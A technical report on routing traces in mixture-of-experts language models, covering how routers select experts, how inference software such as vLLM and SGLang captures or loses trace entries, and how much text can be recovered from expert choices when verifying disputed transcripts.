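# Routing traces in mixture-of-experts models as a forensic record of inference

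## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts, and what a routing trace is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them on each piece of its input. Many large language models now have this design. In each run, the model makes a long series of discrete choices about which subnetworks to use, and a saved record of those choices is called a routing trace. A trace is attractive evidence of what happened in a past run because it comes from inside the computation and is far smaller than the model's full internal state. Developers have mostly saved traces for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its outputs), so much of the evidence about them comes from work done without forensics in mind.

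A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

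In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network and uses all of its weights. A mixture-of-experts layer, in the standard form that *RouterInterp* (2026) describes, replaces that network with several parallel ones, called experts. A small learned function, the router, determines which experts process each token. This allows a model to have more parameters without a proportional increase in the computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

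### The computation in one layer

Let $\mathbf{u}_t$ be the hidden state of token $t$ as it enters the layer, and let the layer have $N$ experts for the router to choose from. The router holds one vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives a raw number, the logit, and a function $\phi$ turns the logits into scores:

$$z_{i,t} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_t, \qquad (s_{1,t},\dots,s_{N,t}) = \phi(z_{1,t},\dots,z_{N,t})$$

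The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $S_t$. Each selected expert gets a gate weight, the number that multiplies its output, and in most recent models the gate weights are the selected scores rescaled to sum to one:

$$S_t = \mathrm{TopK}_i(s_{i,t}), \qquad g_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} s_{j,t}} \quad \text{for } i \in S_t$$

The layer then adds everything up. With $F_i$ for the experts under the router's control and $F^{\text{shared}}_j$ for $N_s$ further experts that process every token, the output is

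$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{u}_t + \sum_{j=1}^{N_s} F^{\text{shared}}_j(\mathbf{u}_t) + \sum_{i \in S_t} g_{i,t}\, F_i(\mathbf{u}_t)$$

The middle term matters for forensics because shared experts run on every token, so the router doesn't choose them and the trace doesn't record them. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert beside the eight that the router selects, all of the same size, so a ninth of its expert computation is missing from the trace. Kimi K3 is an open model of 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Kimi, says the router selects 16 of 896 experts, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, reports two shared experts as well. The shared experts work on the full hidden state, while the selected ones work on a compressed version half as wide, so by parameter count the trace misses about a fifth of K3's active expert computation. The *Beam Model Technical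 Report* (2026) describes a model with no shared experts, where the trace covers every expert that ran. The trace doesn't record attention in any of these models.

### The trace itself

For a run over $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ mixture-of-experts layers, the routing trace is an array

$$R[t, \ell, j] \in \{1,\dots,N\}, \qquad t = 1..T,\quad \ell = 1..L,\quad j = 1..k$$

where $R[t,\ell,j]$ is the identifier of the expert in selection slot $j$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, define it the same way except that they treat the $k$ identifiers as an unordered set. That is the safer reading. A program may happen to store the highest-scoring expert first, but nothing in the definition guarantees it.

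*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) uses "routing trace" for the logits, the selected set of experts and the gate weights together. In this report, the term covers only the identifiers of the selected experts, because it matters a good deal whether the logits and gate weights are also available. A routing record is a trace together with the further fields that make it usable as evidence.

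A model's architecture determines the size of its trace. These figures multiply the number of mixture-of-experts layers by $k$. The layer and expert counts for gpt-oss-20b come from Nuriyev and Kulp, and those for DeepSeek's models come from DeepSeek, which gives the counts for the newer two in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Mixture-of-experts layers | Experts to choose from | k | Identifiers per token |
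|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 256 | 8 | 464 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 256 | 6 | 258 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 366 |

This toy example has three tokens ("The", "cat", "sat"), two layers, four experts per layer and $k = 2$, with invented scores.

| Token | Layer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
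| The | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1, 3 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| The | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2, 4 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| cat | 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2, 3 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| cat | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1, 3 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| sat | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2, 4 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| sat | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1, 4 | 0.60, 0.40 |

The trace keeps only the "Selected" column, twelve numbers in all:

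$$R = \big[\,[[1,3],[2,4]],\;\; [[2,3],[1,3]],\;\; [[2,4],[1,4]]\,\big]$$

The trace does not keep the words, the scores or the gate weights. At layer 1, "cat" reached expert 3 by a router margin (the gap in score between the last expert chosen and the first one not chosen) of only 0.05, while the margin for "The" was 0.40. The trace does not show this difference. The pair [1,3] occurs twice, once for "The" at layer 1 and once for "cat" at layer 2, but the match is meaningless because expert 3 in one layer and expert 3 in the next are separate networks with separate weights. The numbering does not carry over to another model either.

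### Variants that change what an entry means

Models use different rules to select experts from the router's logits, and an expert's identifier in a trace is hard to interpret without knowing which rule selected it.

*RouterInterp* and Wang and colleagues describe routers in which $\phi$ is softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one across all experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses the sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1, and *DeepSeek-V4* replaces that with the square root of the softplus function. All of these functions increase with the logit, so taken alone they change the gate weights but not the ranking of experts for a token, and hence not the trace. Rescaling also changes the gate weights. Wang and colleagues rescale the selected probabilities to sum to one, while the layer in *RouterInterp* uses them unchanged. Two layers could therefore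 produce the same trace but mix their experts in different proportions.

Balancing biases do reach the trace. Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts. DeepSeek-V3's remedy is a number $b_i$ for each expert, which training lowers when the expert has too much work and raises when it has too little. The router selects on the sum and then forgets the bias:

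$$S_t = \mathrm{TopK}_i(s_{i,t} + b_i), \qquad g_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} s_{j,t}}$$

Suppose expert 4 at layer 1 of the toy model has a bias of 0.10 and the others have none. For "cat", its total becomes 0.45, above expert 3's 0.40, and the entry changes from [2,3] to [2,4]. The gate weights still come from the raw scores, 0.80 and 0.35, so they are 0.70 and 0.30. An entry under this rule shows which experts had the highest totals of score plus bias, and a selected expert may have a lower raw score than one that was not selected. The margin between the biased totals measures how close the selection was.

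Models other than DeepSeek's also use this scheme. K3 selects experts by sigmoid score plus bias, and *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, combines a bias with softmax. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds the bias to the logit, before the scoring function, whereas DeepSeek-V3 adds it afterwards. The two orders can rank the same experts differently, so using DeepSeek-V3's order to reproduce Beam's selections could give the wrong experts.

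DeepSeek-V3 also limits each token to experts on at most four nodes (servers with eight processors each), because traffic between nodes is slow. The router rates every node by the sum of its two highest expert scores for that token, keeps the best four nodes, and picks eight experts from those. It can therefore exclude a high-scoring expert if the other experts on its node score low. In the toy model, suppose experts 1 and 2 are on one node, 3 and 4 are on another, and each token can use only one node. For "cat" at layer 1, the first node scores 0.95 and the second 0.75, so the entry becomes [1,2], even though expert 1 has the lowest score of the four. Some entries in a V3 trace thus depend on which experts share a node, and the token's content alone doesn't explain them. *DeepSeek-V4* drops the node limit.

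A limit on expert capacity can make the computation for one token depend on the other tokens in its batch. Some systems cap the number of tokens that an expert accepts from one batch, and Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists overflow and dropped tokens among the persistent problems of sparse routing. If expert 2 in the toy model had room for one token and the software filled places in order, "cat" would take the only place at layer 1. A trace saved at selection would still contain [2,4] for "sat", even though expert 2 never ran on it. Without "cat" in the batch, the computation for "sat" would have been different. A provider usually batches requests from many users, so under a capacity limit one user's trace may not be reproducible from that user's text alone. DeepSeek-V3 avoids this problem because it drops no tokens in training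 or inference. The layer in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) follows V3's routing and also has no capacity limit, so every token reaches its $k$ experts.

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. If every expert in layer 1 of the toy model takes one token, experts 1 and 3 both take "The", expert 2 takes "cat" and expert 4 takes "sat". The number of experts per token now varies, so an array with exactly $k$ slots per token no longer fits. Which experts take an early token also depends on later tokens, which do not exist yet when a model is generating text. Li cites the method's poor fit with token-by-token generation as a reason it did not displace top-$k$ selection in language models.

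DeepSeek-V4, in both its sizes, chooses experts in its first three mixture-of-experts layers with a hash, a fixed function of the token's number in the vocabulary. The choice doesn't depend on the hidden state, so a token gets the same experts in those layers whatever the surrounding text, and the trace entries for those layers carry no information about context. Anyone with the hash function can compute the expected entries for a text without running the model, and so check whether a trace and a text belong together. The check is weak against a deliberate forger, who can compute the entries just as easily.

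In the other variant, a selected expert may do almost no computation. *MoE++* (2024) introduced three such experts: one outputs zero, one copies its input, and one replaces the input with a trained vector. LongCat-Flash includes copying experts in its pool, so the number of feed-forward experts used per token varies. Late in training, it averaged about eight, with a standard deviation of three. Each token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters. The trace fills every slot in either case, so a reader needs a list of the copying experts' identifiers to tell a heavily processed token from one that a layer mostly copied.

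### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

In prefill, a model processes a known sequence, such as a user's prompt, with all tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes the input to the next step. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software keeps a key-value cache, which stores the two vectors (the key and the value) that attention computed for each earlier token at each layer, or a compressed form of them.

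A routing trace lists expert choices under the token that the model is reading. If the prompt is "The cat" and the model continues with "sat", the entries for "cat" come from the computation that produced "sat". The model creates the entries for "sat" only when it reads that token to produce the next one. To see how the model produced a particular token, an investigator has to look one position earlier in the trace.

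Each token's attention covers only that token and earlier ones, so a verifier who has the complete text can run it through the model in a single prefill, without generating anything. Under top-$k$ selection without a capacity limit, exact arithmetic would give the same expert choices as the original decode. In practice, rounding can change the choice when experts' scores are nearly tied, and production systems run the two phases quite differently on hardware. For example, DeepSeek's smallest deployment unit for V3 has 32 processors for prefill and 320 for decode.

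In the same deployment, an expert's identifier in memory may differ from its identifier in the definition. During decoding, the software treats the shared expert as a ninth selected expert. It also keeps duplicates of heavily used experts on other processors and updates the list of duplicates periodically, for instance every ten minutes. A trace therefore has to record the expert rather than the copy that processed the token.

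A serving system can also keep caches after a request ends. When a new prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, DeepSeek-V4's serving software reads the stored entries from disk and recomputes at most a section at the end of the shared text. The model does not run on the rest of the shared text, so the new request produces no expert choices to record for that part.

### What a forensic reader asks of a trace

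Some of the text a model processed may be recoverable from just the expert identifiers in a trace. The trace contains no words, but each choice of expert it records depends on the text, directly in a hashed layer and through the hidden state in other layers.

It is harder to explain from a routing trace why the model produced one output rather than another. The trace records which experts the router picked, but not how much each one contributed or what attention and the shared experts did. Even a complete list of the active components would not be enough to explain the output.

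The remaining question is whether a verifier, who checks the run after the provider has run the model, can recompute it and trust the result. Forcing the second computation to follow the recorded expert choices, which is called replay, may bring it closer to the original. But the trace usually comes from the provider, and a dishonest provider can record any expert identifiers it likes.

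## How inference software captures a trace, and where entries go missing

An inference program normally discards the router's choices as soon as the layer has used them. Keeping a trace requires extra code that copies out the expert identifiers before the next batch overwrites them. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference programs, now have such code, mainly so that reinforcement learning systems can repeat the same choices in training. A training system that loses a trace can discard the sample and generate another, but an investigator usually has only one run to examine, and so needs to know which entries the software loses and whether a lost entry looks different from a real one.

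### One choice on its way through vLLM

vLLM's developers have redesigned the capture code at least twice. The version in release 0.21, which vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* documents, is the easiest to follow. Take the toy model from the previous section with the prompt "The cat", and suppose the router in layer 1 has just selected experts 2 and 3 for "cat". vLLM numbers experts from zero, so it holds the pair as 1 and 2.

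The GPU (the processor that runs the model) processes tokens from many requests at once, and "cat" might be row 57 of the batch. vLLM reserves a buffer in GPU memory with a place for each combination of layer, row and selection slot, and the layer writes its pair there. After the last layer, vLLM starts copying the buffer to the host (the server's ordinary memory) while the GPU starts the next batch. One step later, vLLM checks that the copy has finished, looks up which request and text position row 57 belonged to, and moves the pair into an array it keeps for that request.

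When the request finishes, vLLM splits this array at the end of the prompt and returns two arrays, each with dimensions tokens × layers × $k$. In the documentation's example, a model with 40 expert layers and $k = 22$ reads 100 prompt tokens and generates 50, which gives arrays of 100 × 40 × 22 and 50 × 40 × 22. The split saves space when a caller requests several completions of one prompt, because vLLM stores the shared prompt entries once and keeps a separate array for each completion. But the expert choices that produced the first generated token are in the last row of the prompt array, so anyone who saves only the generation array loses them.

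The example also slightly overstates the number of rows. The model never processes the last token it generates, so that token has no routing choices to record, and 50 generated tokens normally yield 49 rows. If the toy model generates only "sat", the generation array is empty.

Some kernels, which are programs that the GPU runs as one unit, make the identifiers harder to reach. In vLLM's plain path, one function selects the experts and returns their identifiers, which vLLM copies into the buffer. For some 8-bit models, vLLM instead uses a fused kernel from a library called FlashInfer, which both selects the experts and runs them. Code outside the kernel can't access the identifiers, so the kernel has to write them to the buffer itself. FlashInfer's developers added this as an option in a change on GitHub, and the kernel skips the write if the caller doesn't supply a buffer.

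vLLM's earlier method called a Python function from each layer, and it broke under CUDA graphs, which are recordings of GPU operations that the system can run again without going back through Python. The function kept pointing at memory from the time of the recording, so later steps returned stale data. This is a nasty failure for forensics. Stale identifiers are perfectly valid expert numbers, and nothing in the array shows that they belong to other tokens.

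### What capture costs

The vLLM project reports that capture in release 0.21 reduces throughput by about 2% on random data, with 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens per request. It doesn't name the model tested, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Most of the slowdown comes from the write in each layer, since the copy to the host runs in the background. The buffer takes about 14 MB per GPU in an example with 40 layers, $k = 22$, batches of up to 8,192 tokens and two bytes per identifier. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were the same with capture on and off, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the model produced the same tokens.

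The newer code, in vLLM's *routed experts capturer*, has no new throughput figure. It uses four bytes per identifier on the GPU, so the same example would need about 29 MB. Host memory use grows much more, to several gigabytes on a large system, because the newer code reserves space for every token the key-value cache can hold. At one byte per identifier, DeepSeek-V3's 464 identifiers per token would take about 1.9 GB for a cache of four million tokens.

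*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of a complete training loop with and without traces. With traces, time per token rose by 3.45%, and each server used an extra 2.5 GB of host memory during inference. The timing covers both capturing the traces and using them in training, so capture alone probably added less time. Given these figures, a provider can't plausibly claim that capturing traces would drastically slow its service.

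### SGLang and conversations with many turns

SGLang had this feature first, and vLLM's developers built on it for their own first version, merged in January 2026. SGLang returns one array for the whole sequence, including any part of the prompt that came from a cache, so in a long conversation it resends the old rows with every turn. A developer reported on GitHub that this could stall the system for about a second when only about 100 rows were new. Since May 2026, callers have been able to request only the rows from a chosen position onwards. In the developer's example, the second turn returns about 100 rows instead of 500.

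The example's two arrays do not form a complete trace because they omit the row for the last token generated in the first turn. The first array ends one token early because the model has not yet processed that token. The model processes it at the start of the second turn, but the second array starts with the row after it. Starting the second array one position earlier would include the missing row.

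Joining turns can also attach a trace to the wrong history. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system built on SGLang, with a server that stores the exact tokens and expert identifiers from every turn. Each time, the agent sends its conversation back as ordinary messages, and the server checks whether they match what it has stored. The comparison is strict by default, but the loosest built-in setting compares only each message's role and visible text, so two turns that called different tools can count as the same. The server then keeps the stored version without warning, even though it may contain a tool call that the agent's history does not. The trace would still be a correct record of the stored tokens, but an investigator could easily mistake it for a record of the agent's version.

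### Cached prefixes

The largest gap in practice is likely to be text that the model skips because it is already in the cache. Release 0.21 marks the skipped positions with −1, which can't be mistaken for a real entry because no expert has that number. In RadixArk's reference run, in which a coding agent worked over many turns, 96% of the prompt text came from the cache. An investigator who had only the trace from one late turn of such a run would have no routing entries for almost all of the prompt, including the instructions at the top.

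The remedy is to store the expert choices alongside the keys and values from the same computation. Ma and colleagues do this for each layer and each stretch of text, so a request that reuses the cached keys and values also gets the corresponding choices. The new request depends on those earlier choices because its attention reads keys and values that came from them, and recomputed choices for the same text might not match. This is a better justification than the one Ma and colleagues give, which is that the router should choose identically for identical text. Their claim is a little too strong because, as they point out, rounding can change close choices.

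The newer vLLM code works on the same principle. It stores each entry by its token's physical position in the key-value cache, so a request that reuses a block of the cache also gets the block's expert choices. Some rows in one user's trace may therefore come from another user's request, processed earlier in a different batch. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower cache that Xiaomi's developers chose for their own model, in which a request can reuse values and expert choices only from its own earlier turns. The system must recompute text that many requests share, such as a common system prompt, but every row has a known origin.

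The newer vLLM code stores expert identifiers as unsigned numbers, which can't hold −1, and fills empty places with 0, which is also the number of a real expert. A reader can usually tell the difference, because a router that selects several experts selects different ones, so a row of all zeros can't be a real choice. Entries left over from an earlier request are harder to detect. The storage class doesn't clear a block's entries when the cache gives the block to another request, so any place the new request never filled would still hold the old request's choices. vLLM avoids this by reading only the positions that the model has processed, but an error in that count would return plausible entries from another request's text.

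### Interrupted requests

When the cache runs short of memory, vLLM may suspend ("preempt") a request, free its part of the cache, and later run the whole text so far through the model again. Release 0.21 discards the entries it has collected for a preempted request. When the request resumes and finishes, the caller gets an empty field instead of a trace, with no explanation. These losses happen when the system is busy, which may be when an investigator most wants to know what it was doing.

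vLLM's documentation suggests either preventing preemption or rebuilding the trace from the resumed run. Rebuilding fills the array, but with the choices of a second computation. Suppose the model had written 200 tokens before the interruption. The first set of choices produced those tokens, while the second set filled the cache that all later tokens depended on. Where router margins are small, the two sets may differ. An accurate account of the answer needs both, and the array has one row per token.

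When a request is preempted, the newer code reads its entries out of storage. The entries also survive in any block that the cache keeps. If the block has been reassigned, the model has to process that text again, and there are once more two sets of routing choices for it.

Release 0.21 also returns a trace only when the request finishes, even if it streams the text to the user as it is generated. If the server crashes partway through an answer, the user has the partial text but no trace. The newer code also reads the entries out when a request aborts, but it keeps them in ordinary memory until then, so a crash would still destroy them.

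### Rejected guesses

Many systems speed up generation by predicting several tokens ahead with a fast component and having the main model check the predictions in one pass. The main model routes every predicted token to experts, including those it later rejects. vLLM captures all of these routing choices and stores them by position, so the row for the real token overwrites the row for a rejected prediction. It then trims the array to the number of tokens in the output.

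The omission of rejected guesses from the trace matters little to an investigator who wants to explain the text. It matters more to one who wants to know how much work the hardware did, because the hardware processed those guesses too. A comparison of the trace with the measured load on each expert, for example, would have to account for them.

Release 0.21 trims by length alone, which can leave an error in the last row. If the model rejects the guess at the final position, puts another token there, and stops, it never processes the replacement. The only row at that position then belongs to the rejected guess, and trimming to the length of the output keeps it. Discarding the last row avoids this error. Even when that row is correct, it can't have influenced the text, because no token follows it.

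### Configurations that capture does not support

Large models run on many GPUs, and some ways of dividing the work scatter the record of expert choices across them. In sequence parallelism, each GPU in a group routes only its own share of the tokens, so a buffer on one GPU would miss most of the choices. Release 0.21 blocks trace capture under sequence parallelism. It also blocks capture when different GPUs hold different layers, when GPUs divide one long text between them, and when the software schedules the next step before the most recent token is available. In the last case, vLLM would not detect that a request had ended and would lose its trace without reporting an error.

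Refusing is the right decision, since a missing trace misleads nobody. But a provider whose production system uses one of these arrangements has to change the system to capture a trace, and the trace then comes from a different system than the one its customers normally use.

Most of these limits look temporary. The newer code collects the pieces from sequence-parallel GPUs and recognises four batch layouts. vLLM's *gpu model runner* now also passes expert choices through the asynchronous path. vLLM still rejects fused kernels that can't output their expert choices, and models without the full-attention cache it uses to index the entries.

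Small changes between versions can also alter what an array means. An earlier version of vLLM's *routed experts capturer* silently skipped any layer that didn't fit in the buffer, while the latest version raises an error. The earlier version also reserved a place for every layer, including dense layers with no experts, which it left as zeros, whereas the arrays in release 0.21 have places only for expert layers. The same layer index can therefore refer to different layers in two traces of the same model, so a reader needs to know which version wrote each trace.

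### The router's choice and the expert that ran

All of this code records the identifiers when the router selects the experts, so the trace shows what the router chose but not what went wrong afterwards. In a model with a capacity limit, for example, the entry for a dropped token looks like any other. To detect the drop, the software would have to log what each expert received. Without a capacity limit, the chosen experts should be the ones that process the token, unless something fails.

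The trace also does not show which copy of a duplicated expert processed a token. The router chooses a logical expert, whose weights are stored in one or more physical copies. SGLang's *Expert Parallelism* explains that SGLang spreads a model's experts across many GPUs. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a method that counts the tokens for each expert across the system and solves an optimisation problem to divide them among the copies. With this method, which copy processes a user's token depends on what other users are sending at the time.

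Traces for reinforcement learning contain the experts' logical identifiers. *RoutePack* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it moves experts between GPUs to balance the training load, because the move changes which GPU owns an expert but leaves the trace unchanged. For an investigator, which physical copy of an expert ran matters mainly when a copy is faulty or out of date. It can also matter for exact recomputation, because the number of tokens a copy processes together can affect the order of its arithmetic, and hence the rounding.

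A reader should still check that the software recorded the expert identifiers before translating them into physical ones. Each extra copy of an expert has its own physical number, so an identifier above the model's highest expert number suggests that the trace uses physical numbering. A trace without such identifiers could have been recorded before or after the translation.

### Which gaps better software can close

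Most of the missing entries result from decisions that developers can reverse, and vLLM's developers have already reversed several. A program can serve requests without discarding a trace at preemption, holding it in memory until the request ends, or using the same number for an empty slot and a real expert. A provider could also log dropped tokens and physical copies, though this would take more work and more space.

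Reusing cached text and reprocessing text after an interruption help make serving affordable, but both complicate the trace. The model does no new routing for cached text it skips, so those rows have to come from an earlier run. Processing the same text again after an interruption produces a second set of routing choices. Capture code can keep all of these entries and label their sources, but it can't turn them into the record of a single uninterrupted run. A provider that wanted such a record would have to switch off shared caching and preemption for those requests and pay for the extra computation.

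## How much of the text can be recovered from expert choices alone

For one open model, an investigator can recover most of the words from a complete trace of expert choices, without the prompt, the answer or the gate weights. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on expert choices from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and it identified the right token 91.2% of the time. The passages were very short, though, and as of early October 2026 there seems to be no published replication or stronger decoder.

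### The experiment

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b, using prefill only, on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, split into 32-token chunks. For each token, they kept only the trace, which records the four of 32 experts that the router selected at each of the 24 layers. They then tested their decoders on 10 million tokens of other text from the same collection.

The simpler decoder is a three-layer neural network that predicts each token from that token's expert choices alone. Its first guess was right for 63.1% of tokens, and the right token was among its ten best guesses for 84.3%. The better decoder is a transformer that predicts all 32 tokens from their combined expert choices. Unlike the language model, it can use later positions to identify an earlier token. Its first guess was right for 91.2% of tokens, and the right token was among its ten best guesses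 for 94.8%.

At that rate, a 32-token passage contains about three wrong tokens on average. If the errors were independent, only about one passage in twenty would be recovered perfectly. They probably cluster, which would mean more perfect passages and some much worse ones. The average also doesn't show which tokens are wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp chose OpenWebText partly because it contains passwords and API keys (secret codes programs use to log in to services), but common words dominate any average over web text, so a decoder could reach 91% and still be poor at recovering passwords.

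### Why neighbouring tokens help

Text is easier to recover from expert choices because language is predictable. If the expert choices at one position fit "sat" and "sad" about equally well, knowing that the previous tokens were "The cat" makes "sat" the better guess.

The other reason is that attention mixes earlier tokens into the hidden state that the router uses. The choices at "sat" therefore contain some evidence about "The" and "cat", and a decoder given only one position can't separate the effect of the token from that of its context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, showed the effect of context in gpt-oss-20b by placing the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

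Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts. They had the model write 851 C programs from one prompt and compared the expert sets at matching positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. When two equivalent programs had the same token at a position, similarity was 0.83 in the first layer and about 0.6 in the middle layers, or roughly seven and six shared experts out of eight. When the tokens differed, similarity rose from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.22 in the middle layers, or from about one shared expert to three. Random choice would give 0.016. In this model, expert choice in the early layers mostly reflects the token itself, and context has more influence in the middle layers.

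Nuriyev and Kulp's experiment doesn't separate the two reasons. The difference matters to an investigator because the more the decoder relies on predictable language, the more it will tend to replace surprising words with expected ones, and a surprising word may be the important one.

### What the entropy figures establish

Nuriyev and Kulp also calculate how much information a trace could hold. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. There are 35,960 ways to select 4 experts from 32, which sets a limit for each layer and for all 24 together:

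$$\log_2\binom{32}{4} = \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 15.1 \text{ bits}, \qquad 24\log_2\binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}$$

A trace could hold 363 bits per token only if the router used every set equally often and chose independently at each layer. Real routers prefer some sets, so Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each set $S$ occurred at layer $\ell$, wrote that share as $\hat p_\ell(S)$, and estimated the layer's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are:

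$$\hat H_\ell = -\sum_S \hat p_\ell(S)\,\log_2 \hat p_\ell(S)$$

The 24 estimates add up to 206 bits. This is still an upper limit, because layers with related choices share information that the sum counts more than once, and the early layers' choices are closely related. By comparison, identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes $\log_2 201{,}088 \approx 17.6$ bits if all are equally likely, and fewer in real text, where some tokens are more likely than others.

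The 363 and 206 are upper bounds, and the true figure could be far below both, so they don't show that the trace holds enough information to identify each token more than ten times over. Entropy also measures how much the choices vary, whatever the cause. If a router selected experts purely by the previous token, its choices could have high entropy and still contain nothing about the current token.

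A single layer can choose only 35,960 different sets of experts, which is too few to give each of the 201,088 possible tokens its own set. No decoder could therefore identify every possible token from one layer's choice at that position alone.

The decoder's measured accuracy is much better evidence, and it gives a limit in the useful direction. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the uncertainty that remains after a guess with error rate $e$ among $V$ possibilities:

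$$H(\text{token} \mid \text{guess}) \le h(e) + e\log_2(V-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

For the sequence decoder, $e = 0.088$, which gives $0.43 + 1.55 \approx 2.0$ bits. So on text like the test set, someone with the trace of a 32-token passage has, on average, at most about 2 bits of uncertainty left per token. The same calculation for the single-token decoder gives about 7.5 bits.

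### How far the result reaches

Real conversations run to thousands of tokens, and Nuriyev and Kulp haven't systematically tested long passages. Cutting a long trace into 32-token pieces wouldn't reproduce their conditions, because each of their chunks started with no earlier text, while the expert choices in a piece from the middle of a conversation depend on all the text before it. Hayashi and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect by following 20 pairs of programs after the two texts diverged. Where both had the same token, routing similarity was 0.58 just after the split and 0.29 after 200 steps. A decoder for long conversations would probably need to be trained on long conversations. It might then do better than 91%, since it would have more context, or worse, since the same token would appear with more varied expert choices.

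The tests also used all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated each layer's entropy but did not train decoders on partial traces. Losing one early layer may have little effect on how much text can be recovered, since the early layers are largely redundant, but that is a guess.

Their use of prefill is probably a smaller limitation than it looks, because the same tokens lead to the same expert choices in decode except where rounding changes them. The kind of text may matter more. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts with different meanings could use nearly the same experts during prefill but different ones once the model began to generate. A decoder trained on web pages might therefore perform quite differently on a model's own reasoning, which is often what an investigator wants to read.

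Nuriyev and Kulp also did not try their decoder on a second model. It would very likely fail without retraining, because each model numbers its experts arbitrarily. The need to retrain is a small obstacle for an open model, since anyone can run the model on public text and collect as many pairs of text and trace as they like. For a closed model, only the provider, or someone with logs that contain both text and traces, can train a decoder.

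Replacing a share of the identifiers with random experts, to imitate faulty measurements, lowered accuracy as the share rose, but some of the text could still be recovered. This is plausible because the trace is redundant. Each token has 96 identifiers, so if one in ten is wrong, about 86 are still right. But this is a mild test, because the faults that inference software introduces are rarely spread evenly. When a cached prefix leaves whole rows empty, the decoder has only the neighbouring rows to work from, and when rows shift by one position, every choice is matched to the wrong token.

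Later papers have cited the result without replicating it. Hayashi and colleagues quote the 91.2% figure, and *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the attack in its review of what routing leaks. Nuriyev and Kulp have published their data and code, so a replication on gpt-oss-20b should take fairly little work.

### Checking a disputed transcript

Suppose a provider's transcript shows the model recommending 10 mg of a drug, but the user remembers 40 mg. If a routing trace survives, the obvious test is to decode it and compare the result with each version. Even an accurate transcript would differ from the decoded text at about three positions in 32, so a few mismatches are only weak evidence that a version is false. Mismatches at half the positions would be strong evidence, provided the decoder suits the model and the kind of text.

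It is better to use the decoder's probabilities than its single best guess. For a trace $R$ and two versions $A$ and $B$ of equal length, the investigator computes

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid R)}{p(B \mid R)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(A_t \mid R)}{p(B_t \mid R)}$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the tokens at position $t$. A positive total favours $A$, and only the positions where the versions differ contribute to it. But the decoder's taste for predictable text affects these probabilities too, so an investigator should first see how it scores known transcripts with similar edits.

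Some edits are easier to detect than others. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared expert use for pairs of tokens in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts across its layers. The router selected 333 experts at significantly different rates for "I" and a semicolon, but only 87 for the digits "1" and "2". The trace still distinguishes the digits to some extent, but it is probably weaker evidence about a changed dose than about a rewritten sentence.

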